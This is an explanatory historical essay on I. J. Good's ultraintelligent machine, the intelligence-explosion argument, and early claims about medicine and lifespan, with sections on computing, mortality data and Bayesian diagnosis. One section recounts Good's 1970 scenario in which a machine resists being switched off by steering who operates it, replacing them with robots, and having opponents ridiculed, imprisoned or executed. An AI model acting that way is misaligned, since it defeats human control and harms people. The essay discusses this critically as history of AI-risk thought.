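# The ultraintelligent machine in the 1960s and 1970s, and early claims that it would transform medicine and extend life

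## What were computers, medicine and forecasting like when the idea appeared?

I. J. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that such a machine would design still better machines and so set off what he called an intelligence explosion. He expected medicine to be among the first sciences to benefit. When the paper appeared, a powerful computer filled a room and antibiotics had been in ordinary use for about twenty years. Over the next two decades, popular writers linked thinking machines to promises of automatic diagnosis and very long lives.

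### I. J. Good

Irving John Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, in May 1941. He spent nearly two years there working on German naval messages with Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before anyone had built one. Good then moved to a group under Max Newman, whose work on breaking German teleprinter ciphers led to the electronic machine Colossus. It had 1,500 vacuum tubes and read 5,000 characters a second from paper tape, according to the film-maker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

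After the war Good worked on computers at Manchester, again with Turing and Newman, and then went back to government code-breaking until 1959. His 1965 paper lists two addresses, Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton in Berkshire. In 1967 he moved to the United States, where he taught statistics at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute until 1994.

Good was a Bayesian statistician. Bayesians give a hypothesis a starting probability, which may be little more than a personal judgement, and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Good's friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat that Good had at some point raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1. Good wanted to be able to learn from evidence, and the rule multiplies the starting odds by a number that measures the evidence, so odds of zero always stay at zero. Good wrote that in 1950 very few statisticians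 accepted that starting probabilities belong in every practical inference. Those who did were still a minority in the mid-1960s. He carried the habit of assigning probabilities into his writing on machines, where he readily gave odds, prices and dates for things that nobody had built.

### What computers could do

Two examples of what computers had managed beyond arithmetic come from Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay of 1962: they could play draughts, and they could prove elementary theorems. The draughts program that he cited was the work of Arthur Samuel at IBM, and it improved with practice. For theorem proving Good described a proof that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Call the apex O and the base corners A and B. The usual classroom proof draws an extra line from O down to the base and compares the two halves. The computer's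 proof needs no extra line, because it compares the whole triangle with its own mirror image:

- side OA equals side OB, and side OB equals side OA;
- the angle at O is the same in both;
- two sides and the angle between them match, so triangle AOB is congruent to triangle BOA, and the angle at A equals the angle at B.

Good counted this proof among the computer proofs that were better than any the programmers would have thought of. Pappus of Alexandria had found the same argument in the fourth century, but the computer's rediscovery of it still undercut the cliché of the time that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. Good granted that the programs had not yet produced much really original thought. He expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially over the following eight years, mainly because programming was getting easier. A program change that had once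 taken weeks now took minutes.

The IBM 7090, a leading scientific computer of 1960, cost about $3 million, performed roughly 229,000 additions a second and had a main memory of about 150 kilobytes. A phone with eight gigabytes of memory has some 50,000 times as much. No computer of the period could take instructions in ordinary typed English, and Good thought that none would until machines could translate between languages almost perfectly. Draughts and school geometry suited these computers because both have complete rules and need only a few symbols to describe any position or figure. A few researchers had begun to try computers on medical diagnosis, which lacks complete rules and involves cases that take more than a few symbols to describe.

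### What medicine had achieved

Optimists about medicine had much better evidence than optimists about computers. Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999) found in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States* that American deaths from infection fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980. The decline was particularly rapid between 1938 and 1952, at 8.2% a year, or about 70% in total. Sulfa drugs, penicillin and streptomycin all came into wide use during or just before those years.

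*Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes an early cure with penicillin. In March 1942 a 33-year-old woman lay delirious in a hospital in New Haven, Connecticut, with a streptococcal infection that sulfa drugs, blood transfusions and surgery had failed to stop. Her doctors injected a tiny amount of penicillin, then an obscure experimental drug. Her temperature dropped sharply overnight, and she lived to be 90. A combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough followed in 1949, and Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in 1955.

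Drugs and vaccines did not do all of this, as tuberculosis shows. By the CDC's figures, it killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 46 in 1940, before any antibiotic could treat it. Less crowded housing and public control programs account for much of that decline. After streptomycin arrived, the rate fell from 39.9 in 1945 to 9.1 in 1955, which means it dropped by about three quarters in ten years, when a similar drop had previously taken forty. Selman Waksman, who had led the team that isolated streptomycin, wrote in 1964 that the "final chapter" of the fight against tuberculosis seemed to be at hand. That was a reasonable conclusion from the falling death rate, though it turned out to be wrong because of drug-resistant strains and AIDS.

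By the 1960s, heart disease and cancer had long since replaced infections as the leading causes of death in the United States, and stroke ranked third. No drug cured these diseases the way penicillin cured many infections. Among men, deaths from heart disease and lung cancer were rising, largely because so many men had taken up cigarettes early in the century. Heart disease and cancer are still the top two causes. *US life expectancy on track to reach record high* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that heart disease killed nearly 695,000 Americans in 2025 and cancer nearly 623,000. Together they caused about 43% of the 3.09 million deaths counted in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026).

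### Life expectancy and maximum lifespan

Life expectancy is the average number of years a group would live if the death rates of a given year continued. To calculate it for 1965, for example, statisticians apply that year's risk of dying at each age to an imaginary 100,000 newborns and average their ages at death. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the official American figures. Its figures for 1900 cover only the places that then registered deaths, which were ten states and the District of Columbia.

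| Year | Both sexes | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| 1965 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 73.8 |
| 2024 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 81.4 |

No official figure for 2025 was available when McPhillips wrote in July 2026, but the death rate had fallen again and another record was likely. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics put life expectancy for 2022 to 2024 at 83.0 years for females and 79.1 for males (*National life tables*, 2025).

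Because life expectancy at birth is based on a single year's death rates, it can change sharply from one year to the next. The American figure fell to 39.1 years in 1918, during the great influenza epidemic, and was back at 54.7 a year later. The 1918 figure is how long people would have lived on average if that year's death rates had lasted throughout their lives, and no generation of Americans had an average lifespan that short.

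American life expectancy barely rose in the years around Good's papers. It was 69.6 years in 1954 and 70.2 in 1968, a gain of about seven months in fourteen years. For men it slipped from 66.7 to 66.6. By 1965, overall life expectancy had risen 23 years since the start of the century, but hardly any of that gain was recent. Most of the easy improvement had come from reducing infection, and by then there was much less infection left to prevent.

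Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any member of a species is known to have reached. For humans the accepted record is 122 years, the age at which Jeanne Calment died in France in 1997. Maximum lifespan can stay the same while the average age at death rises. Suppose that five people die at the ages of 1, 60, 70, 80 and 89. Their average age at death is 60 and the greatest is 89. If a vaccine saves the infant, who then lives to 76, the average rises to 75, but the greatest age is still 89 and nobody in the group has aged more slowly.

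Something close to this happened in the twentieth century. According to the CDC, children under five accounted for 30.4% of American deaths in 1900 and 1.4% in 1997. A life expectancy of 47 reflected the deaths of many small children, and a fair number of adults still lived to 70. Even at the death rates of 2024, Arias and colleagues calculate that 59% of newborns would reach 80 but only about 2% would reach 100, and those who did could expect to live another 2.2 years on average.

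A forecast that life expectancy will reach 85 needs different evidence from a forecast that people will live to 150. Fewer deaths at ordinary ages would be enough to raise life expectancy to 85, but to reach 150 somebody would have to outlive everyone on record by nearly thirty years. Falling infant deaths are no evidence that this will happen. Many of the claims made in the 1960s and 1970s shift from one kind of forecast to the other.

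### Futurology and the confidence of experts

Futurology is writing that forecasts society and technology decades or more ahead. The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim coined the word in the 1940s, and by the late 1960s futurology was both a popular genre and paid work. Its writers had varied backgrounds. Arthur C. Clarke (*Profiles of the Future*, 1962) wrote science fiction. Dennis Gabor (*Inventing the Future*, 1963) was the physicist who invented holography. Herman Kahn (*The Year 2000*, 1967, with Anthony Wiener) had analysed nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by US Air Force contracts. Alvin Toffler was a journalist whose *Future Shock* (1970) sold millions of copies.

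Armed forces, government departments and large companies paid for forecasting studies because they had to commit money to weapons, roads or factories that would take many years to finish. Ordinary readers bought paperbacks of predictions. Neither group could check the predictions for twenty or thirty years, so forecasters had little reason to be cautious.

Good was one of the scientific forecasters. His 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited and subtitled "An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas". He asked readers to treat the ideas as unfinished, which writers of popular forecasts seldom did.

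Experts of Good's generation had some reason for confidence. During the war they had seen governments spend heavily on laboratory discoveries and turn them into working technology within a few years. Physicists in Germany split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. Penicillin, discovered in 1928, went almost unused for more than a decade, until the war made it urgent and manufacturers learned to produce it in quantity. People who had lived through this tended to think that hard problems could be solved with money and organisation. Barrat suggests that Good was hopeful because machines had helped to defeat one mortal threat in the 1940s, so a much cleverer machine might deal with the threats of the 1960s. This is plausible, but Barrat inferred it after Good's death from conversations with his friends, and he acknowledges that the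 path from Bletchley to the intelligence explosion was indirect.

The confidence was also uneven. Good recalled that when Turing published his article on machine thought in 1950, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. Even those who believed in it could misjudge the timing. Good wrote in his 1965 paper that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed in 2000. In 1962 he had guessed, "for what it is worth", that machines would be able to outdo human scientists in 1978.

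## Where did the ultraintelligent machine come from, and how did Good argue for it?

Good's guess of 1978 gave a date for the intelligence explosion, an idea he had been working towards since 1951. Other people had already thought of parts of it, and Good went through several versions before the one that later writers quote.

### Von Neumann and Turing

The idea that machines will displace people is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world", and he wanted all of them destroyed. lukeprog recounts this in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines. The machines Butler describes become more capable because people keep improving them.

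John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the first electronic computers, asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could build something more complicated than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last, but living things descend from much simpler ancestors. To reconcile these observations, von Neumann proposed a "critical size" below which machines can make only simpler machines. Above it, he said in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which lukeprog quotes, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. He measured size by the number of elementary parts, such as switches, girders and artificial muscles, and guessed that the threshold lay in the millions.

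He imagined a building machine that floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It reads a coded description of an object, picks up the parts it needs and puts them together. The description can be of anything, so the object need not be simpler than the builder. If the machine has a description of itself and a device for copying descriptions, it can reproduce. But it cannot write a better description than the one it receives. In living things, chance mutation and natural selection improve the description very slowly, whereas Good later argued that a machine could design the improvements itself.

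Turing presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, where Max Newman, Good's former chief at Bletchley, was a regular panellist. Turing described how machines might learn from experience, and said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did not base this prediction on machines designing other machines.

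### Good's versions before 1965

Good's own first remark came in the same year, in a review of a textbook on computers by the mathematician Douglas Hartree. Hartree had called it an "exciting" question whether machines would ever think for themselves, by which he meant handling symbols in unpredictable but useful ways. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, answered that if future machines could do this, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, since it was a question of finding the right program. The program would need some randomness, which a list of random numbers in the machine's memory could supply. Good wrote that a nearly human or superhuman machine could become "a modern oracle", and that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior when it "could do its own programming". He did not take the idea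 further because such speculation did not suit such a matter-of-fact book.

That remark contains a threshold but no runaway. Good nevertheless cited it in both 1962 and 1965 as an earlier statement of the idea.

The runaway appears in Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which grew out of a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Most of the paper concerns the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to use it to make a machine form concepts such as "square" and "circle" without anyone programming the definitions. Good was not much impressed. He noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and he put the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions.

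Near the end, he wrote that once somebody had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could start designing a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

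Good also thought that an artificial brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had used. If so, people would have very little time between having no very good machines and having a great many extremely good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

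Good had written about the self-improving machine, the danger of extermination and an "explosion" in print six years before his 1965 paper. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* nevertheless dates the concept to the 1965 paper, as do many later accounts.

In his 1962 essay Good tried to show that the first such machine was within reach. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in abilities that people share with other animals. The main problem was therefore to match the inborn abilities of a small lizard, an animal that could never learn draughts. He estimated the cost of what came next only roughly:

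1. Going from the lizard to a human baby would probably multiply the expense many times.
2. Going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton, and beyond, would add only a small percentage.
3. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

The inference from evolution is weak, because evolution had no goal of producing intelligence and the time it took need not reflect the difficulty. Still, the order of difficulty was a good guess, since Samuel's program played respectable draughts decades before any robot could scramble over rough ground like a lizard. By 1965 Good had placed the main difficulty at a higher level of animal intelligence, writing that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

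The step to Newton has better support. Newton's brain was made of the same materials as anyone else's and was about the same size, so his much greater achievements must have come from a small difference in construction. If small differences have similar effects in machines, there is little reason for progress to stop at the level of an average person.

### The argument of 1965

Good finished a first draft of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in April 1963 and revised it slightly in May 1964. The famous argument takes up one paragraph of a paper nearly sixty pages long. Set out in steps, it runs:

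1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. This is the definition.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.
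6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The fifth step is a condition: the machine must be cooperative enough to tell people how to control it. Good gave no argument that this would hold, and it is an odd condition because people would need the machine to cooperate before they had any means of making it do so. Readers often miss the condition because some quotations omit it. One online collection of quotations from Good, for example, ends the sentence just before it. Good also left it out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

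Good also had to answer people who saw no point in the project. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no need for a machine with human intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This repeats his argument about the step from baby to Newton, but with a higher cost estimate.

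Good valued the machine in units of John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, which an economist named Carter had put at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, and doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build it. A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the spending. But Good saw that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make the human race redundant. If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, the calculation can't guide anyone who can't estimate the odds of each.

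Good's paper opens with the flat statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he argued at most that such a machine could be very useful for survival. He did not show that people would fail to survive without one.

### Does a better designer mean a runaway?

The argument's weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. The definition implies that the machine designs better than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself.

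If people with a design ability of 100 build a machine with an ability of 150, the machine can certainly repeat their achievement, and probably faster. Whether it can build a machine of 160 depends on how hard 160 is to reach. The people's success is some evidence that it can, since they built something above their own level. But a whole industry, with tools and decades of accumulated knowledge, would have built the first machine, and Good's definition compares the machine only with a single person, "any man however clever". His 1962 essay partly answers this objection by suggesting that the machines could communicate far faster than a human committee and so act as a single machine.

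Machines could keep improving forever without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 and the second 150. If each later gain is half the previous one, the next machines reach 175, 187.5 and so on, but never pass 200. If each machine is instead 50% better than the last, the tenth after the first reaches nearly 5,800.

The speed matters as well. Write *I* for the ability of the best machine, with *I* = 1 at the start, and suppose that ability improves at the rate

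d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*k*

where *t* is time in years, *c* sets the initial pace and *k* measures how much a gain in ability helps with the next gain. Take *c* as 0.1, so that progress begins at 10% a year.

- With *k* = ½, each improvement is harder to get than the last, and ability reaches 36 after a century.
- With *k* = 1, growth is exponential, and ability reaches about 22,000 after a century.
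- With *k* = 2, ability doubles in five years, reaches ten times its starting level in nine, and becomes infinite in the tenth.

No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so in the last case some physical limit would have to stop the growth. Good assumed that *k* is large enough for a runaway when he wrote "unquestionably", but he gave no evidence about its size.

Good's argument did not depend on unlimited growth, however. In a note to the 1962 essay, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", so growth that was very fast for ten years and then stopped far above the human level would qualify. Diminishing returns defeat the claim only if they set in close to what people can already do.

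Good also considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a ceiling. Machines might then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for work that needed a huge memory but little intelligence. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he looked to specially bred men and women for the explosion in science. But he thought it "odds on" that machines had no such ceiling, and added that if there was one, the human geniuses might find a way past it.

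In another note, Good considered why people are not cleverer than they are. One possible reason is that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would be too hard to organise and would become unbalanced, as a company or a country can when it is too large. Good preferred more ordinary explanations. The neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much electrical noise, the head about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, and the body about as tall as the bones allow. These are limits on animals, and a machine the size of a building would not have to fit inside a skull. This is a good answer to the claim that human intelligence marks a natural maximum, but very large machines could still have organisational problems of their own. Good also passed on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on small artificial networks may mislead people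 about large ones.

A short comment by another editor of the volume follows the essay and makes a different objection, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to solve them. The editor's example is psychical research, which now looks like a poor choice, but the objection does not depend on it. Human science gives the objection some support, because the number of researchers has grown dramatically while research productivity has fallen. *Does AI speed up research?* describes this pattern as ideas getting harder to find. These diminishing returns per researcher are weaker evidence about machines, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a machine researcher in minutes, while training a human one takes more than twenty years.

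Experiments also take time, however clever the person or machine planning them. If a project takes six months of thinking and programming and four months of running tests, a machine that does the first part a hundred times faster still needs just over four months, so it finishes only about two and a half times as fast. To go much faster, it must need fewer tests. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research judgement in language models, therefore treats the choice of experiments as a way to get more from the same hardware. It cites a forecast that without better choices, limited hardware and waiting times would bring "sharply diminishing returns".

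Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's 1965 argument in *Technological Singularity* and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also described what would happen if Good's third step failed because people could not automate design work. Hardware improvements would begin to level off early in the 21st century. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age.

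By 2026 researchers were measuring how well machines do one part of this work, judging what is worth trying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers who had discussed their disagreements. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Human agreement was an estimated 77%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 60%, where chance would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so it may have been barely better than chance. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers distinguishes research whose results are easy to check from research whose results are hard to check. Work on faster or cheaper AI systems belongs mostly to the first kind, which is also the most important kind for Good's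 argument. *TASTE* tested the second kind, so its result is only weak evidence against his premise that machines can outdo people at designing machines.

In 1959, Good expected a sharp threshold, with no really useful machine until just before the intelligence explosion. The result does not fit that expectation, because people were already using models widely in 2026, when the models still judged research proposals worse than experienced researchers did. No machine yet meets his definition, which requires it to be far ahead of people in every intellectual activity.

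### How Good expected people to build it

Most of the 1965 paper is about how the first machine might work. Good expected a very large network of artificial neurons, with an ordinary computer attached for calculations and a big, slower store of information. People would teach it much as they teach a child, through rewards, corrections and conversation. It would have something like eyes, a sense of touch and artificial limbs, because people would find it easier to teach a machine that acted on physical objects.

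Good chose a network because the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using many of them at once. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about five billion neurons by his estimate. Electronic parts might soon be a million times as fast as a neuron, but a machine that did one thing at a time would still be 5,000 times slower than a cortex whose neurons were all doing useful work at once. The machine would therefore probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of parts working at the same time. Good was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may need many of them just to guard against errors. In that case, a machine made of reliable parts could manage with fewer operations.

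Wiring so many parts together looked hopeless, so Good suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two artificial neurons would be strongly connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and learning would consist of improving the tuning. He also thought money could replace ingenuity, since a carelessly designed machine with ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one with a billion.

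The theory behind the network came from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that keep one another active for about half a second. A familiar word might have its own assembly. While one assembly is active, it suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex, so a person has roughly one conscious thought at a time.

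Good added subassemblies, which are smaller, more densely connected groups of neurons within an assembly. When the assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, without dominating the cortex. These traces of recent thoughts, together with sensory input, determine which assembly becomes active next. Two ideas are associated because they share subassemblies.

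Good used the words "bus", "ferry" and "fare" as an example. Suppose the assembly of neurons for "bus" consists of groups 1 to 6, and the assembly for "ferry" consists of groups 4 to 9. The shared groups, 4, 5 and 6, respond to what buses and ferries have in common, such as carrying passengers. Someone who often hears "bus" and "fare" together develops strong connections from groups 1 to 6 to the assembly for "fare". When that person thinks of a ferry, groups 4, 5 and 6 become active and help to activate the assembly for "fare", even if the person has never heard "ferry" and "fare" together. The shared groups may in time grow into an assembly of their own, for the word "vehicle". A machine that only counted how often pairs of words occur together would not detect the link between "ferry" and "fare". It would also have to keep counts for about 450 million pairs if its vocabulary had 30,000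 words.

The theory also explains how people remember things in order. The number pi begins 3.14159. Someone reciting it has to say 4 after the first 1 and 5 after the second, so the latest digit alone does not determine the next. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part memorised, any six consecutive digits determine the one that follows. For example, 415926 leads to 5. Good supposed that each digit's assembly leaves behind subassemblies that die out at different times, so the ones still active record which digits came recently and how long ago. This could be tested, because a person who recites slowly enough should lose their place, and the slowest speed that still works would show how long the subassemblies stay active.

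To guess the size of an assembly Good used a method of indexing documents on punched cards, which he had already compared with the brain in his 1959 report. Each card has *N* places for holes. The librarian assigns every index term *n* of those places at random, and punches a document's card in all the places that belong to any of its *r* terms. A card can carry the greatest variety of patterns when holes fill half of it, which means that

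(1 − *n*/*N*)^*r* = ½.

Good set *r* at 20 because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair, which suggests that about twenty clues are enough to identify something. That makes *n*/*N* about 0.034. By analogy, a word would occupy roughly a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex, an estimate Good called "not much better than a guess". Two unrelated words would then share a nine-hundredth of the cortex, or more than five million neurons. Seven unrelated words would on average share less than one neuron, so the brain could represent what six ideas have in common but hardly more.

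Nobody had tested the subassembly theory, and Good presented it as speculation. The intelligence explosion does not depend on the theory, since any method of building the first machine would do. Still, the theory was a good forecast of the general approach. The large language models of the 2020s are artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, and they represent a word as a pattern across many units that other words also use. They do not use radio transmitters, and engineers built them without first finding out how the brain stores a word.

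### His dates

Good gave or implied a date at least four times.

| Text | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 report | A "really useful" artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 essay | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 paper | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not, within the twentieth century |
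| 1970 article | An ultraintelligent machine | Within a few decades |

The 1959 estimate assumed that somebody would build the machine within a hundred years, which Good again thought more likely than not. Its midpoint is 1979, almost the same as his 1962 guess. After that, his dates became later and vaguer. No such machine existed in 1978 or in 2000. A forecast of "more probable than not" can be reasonable and still fail, but all three forecasts, made within six years, were too early, which suggests that Good underestimated the work needed to reach the first machine. The failed dates don't affect his argument about what would happen after that machine was built, because none of its steps depends on a date.

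### The warnings of 1970

By 1970 Good was less concerned with proving that the machine would come and gave more attention to its dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still in the future. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers, but the proposal drew little response. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and the safeguards by 1980.

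People had already suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power as a safeguard. Good did not think it was "as simple as that", because the machine could ensure that its operators would be unwilling to do so. It could recommend who should operate it, and advise its owners to pay them well and to choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace the operators with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the English workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and eventually have them imprisoned or executed.

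The scenario assumes that the machine has some reason to avoid being turned off and that people keep taking its advice. The second assumption is easy to accept, since people would have built the machine for its advice. Good left the first open, and concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. The scenario would also fail at its first step if the owners took advice about operators from somebody other than the machine.

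Vinge complained in 1993 that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his argument, namely that such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to the paragraph Vinge quoted but not to Good's work as a whole, since Good had written about extermination in 1959 and about losing control of the switch in 1970.

Good's 1970 article also makes the docility condition in his 1965 paper harder to accept. In the 1965 paper, people learn how to control the machine by asking it, but in the 1970 article they lose control by following its advice. Good did not entirely give up the earlier idea. In 1982, lukeprog notes, he was considering how to make a machine ethical when philosophers had failed to settle their problems in 2,500 years, and he would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the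 answers.

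## What did Good expect such machines to do for medicine?

Good wrote very little about medicine in his work on ultraintelligent machines. He mentioned it twice in the 1962 essay. Once machines were designing better machines, he expected "giant strides every month" on pressing problems "such as those of medicine and of information retrieval". He also expected the machines to cause unemployment, because robots would do so much of the work, and overpopulation, "owing to the elimination of disease".

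In the essay, Good presented the end of disease as the cause of a new problem, which he expected the machines to help with by giving political and economic advice. He did not name a disease that a machine would cure or describe how it would find a cure. He predicted all this for 1978, which was then sixteen years away.

### From a clever machine to the end of disease

Good's two remarks rest on a chain of steps that he never wrote out.

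| Step | Good's support for it |
|---|---|
| Machines cleverer than people would greatly speed up science | He argued for it |
| Medicine would speed up as much as other sciences | He assumed it |
| Faster medical research would eliminate disease | He assumed it |
| Without disease, far fewer people would die each year | He assumed it |
| The population would then grow too large | He assumed it |

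Good listed medicine because its problems were urgent, but urgent problems may still take a long time to solve. The editor who objected that some problems might be intractable also thought that human scientists might keep an advantage in some of them, because they could get clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. Doctors may gather such clues at the bedside.

The largest step in the argument is from faster research to the elimination of disease. "Giant strides" refers to the speed of research, but even fast research will eliminate disease only if every disease has a discoverable cure or means of prevention, and Good gave no reason to believe this.

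Ending disease would not automatically cause overpopulation either. A country with a million births a year and an average lifespan of 70 years will eventually have a stable population of 70 million. If ending disease raised the average lifespan to 85 years, the population would settle at 85 million, about a fifth more. It would keep growing after that only if births kept rising or people also stopped dying of old age. Good did not say whether he counted old age as a disease.

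Good did not predict how long people would live, either in this essay or in the 1965 paper. The closest he came to promising long life was his remark in 1965 that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", which refers to the species, not individuals. Where he mentioned the length of a human life in that paper, he assumed an ordinary one, putting the upper limit of long-term memory at a hundred years. He also supposed that medium-term memories last about a month in people under 30 but only a week in people over 50.

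### Medicine in the papers of 1965 and 1970

The 1965 paper has even less about medicine than the 1962 essay. Good wrote that the machines would create social problems but might be able to solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men".

His other medical remark was more practical. He had described how a computer could sort library documents and index terms into matching groups, which he called clumps, and he added in brackets that the method could also sort diseases. Symptoms would replace the index terms, and people would replace the documents. The computer starts with a table with a row for each symptom and a column for each person. It divides the symptoms into two groups and the people into two groups, adjusts the two divisions in turn until each group of people matches one group of symptoms as closely as possible, and then splits the groups again. A small group of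 people who share a small group of symptoms might have the same disease. Good thought that "a computer of the next generation" could perhaps manage the calculation.

In the abstract of his 1970 article, Good mentioned "numerous future applications" of computers but did not name medicine. None of the passages that Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog) quotes from the article is about diagnosis or lifespan.

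### Diagnosis as weighing evidence

By 1970 Good was also working on medicine directly, with Wilfred Card, a gastroenterologist who became a professor at the University of Glasgow. Their article in the British Medical Journal, *Logical foundations of medicine* (Card and Good, 1971), cites a 1959 paper in which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted applied logic and probability to the way doctors reason. Card later explained the approach to doctors in a two-part teaching film, *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine*. Good does not appear in it, so its opinions about doctors and computers are Card's. In Part One (Card, 1975), Card credits Good with the approach's basic term, "indicant", which means any piece of evidence that might bear on the probability that a disease is present, such as a symptom, a laboratory result or the way a patient points to a pain.

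The calculation starts with how common the disease is. If 1% of the patients at a clinic have it, the odds are 1 to 99. A doctor then observes finding A, which is nine times as probable in a patient with the disease as in one without it, so its Bayes factor is 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. The doctor also observes finding B, which is independent of A and has a Bayes factor of 20. This raises the odds to 20 to 11, a probability of about 65%.

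Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose that A occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, and B in 80% and 4%. Out of 100,000 patients:

| Patients | With the disease | Without it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Those with A | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| Those with A and B | 720 | 396 | 64.5% |

Good preferred to add. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. At Bletchley Park, Turing had measured it in bans, named after Banbury, the town where a printer made the sheets for one of the code-breaking methods. One ban multiplies the odds by ten. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so

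weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor).

The starting odds of 1 to 99 are −19.96 decibans. A adds 9.54 and B adds 13.01, giving a total of 2.59. That equals odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a probability of about 65%. A total of zero would mean even odds.

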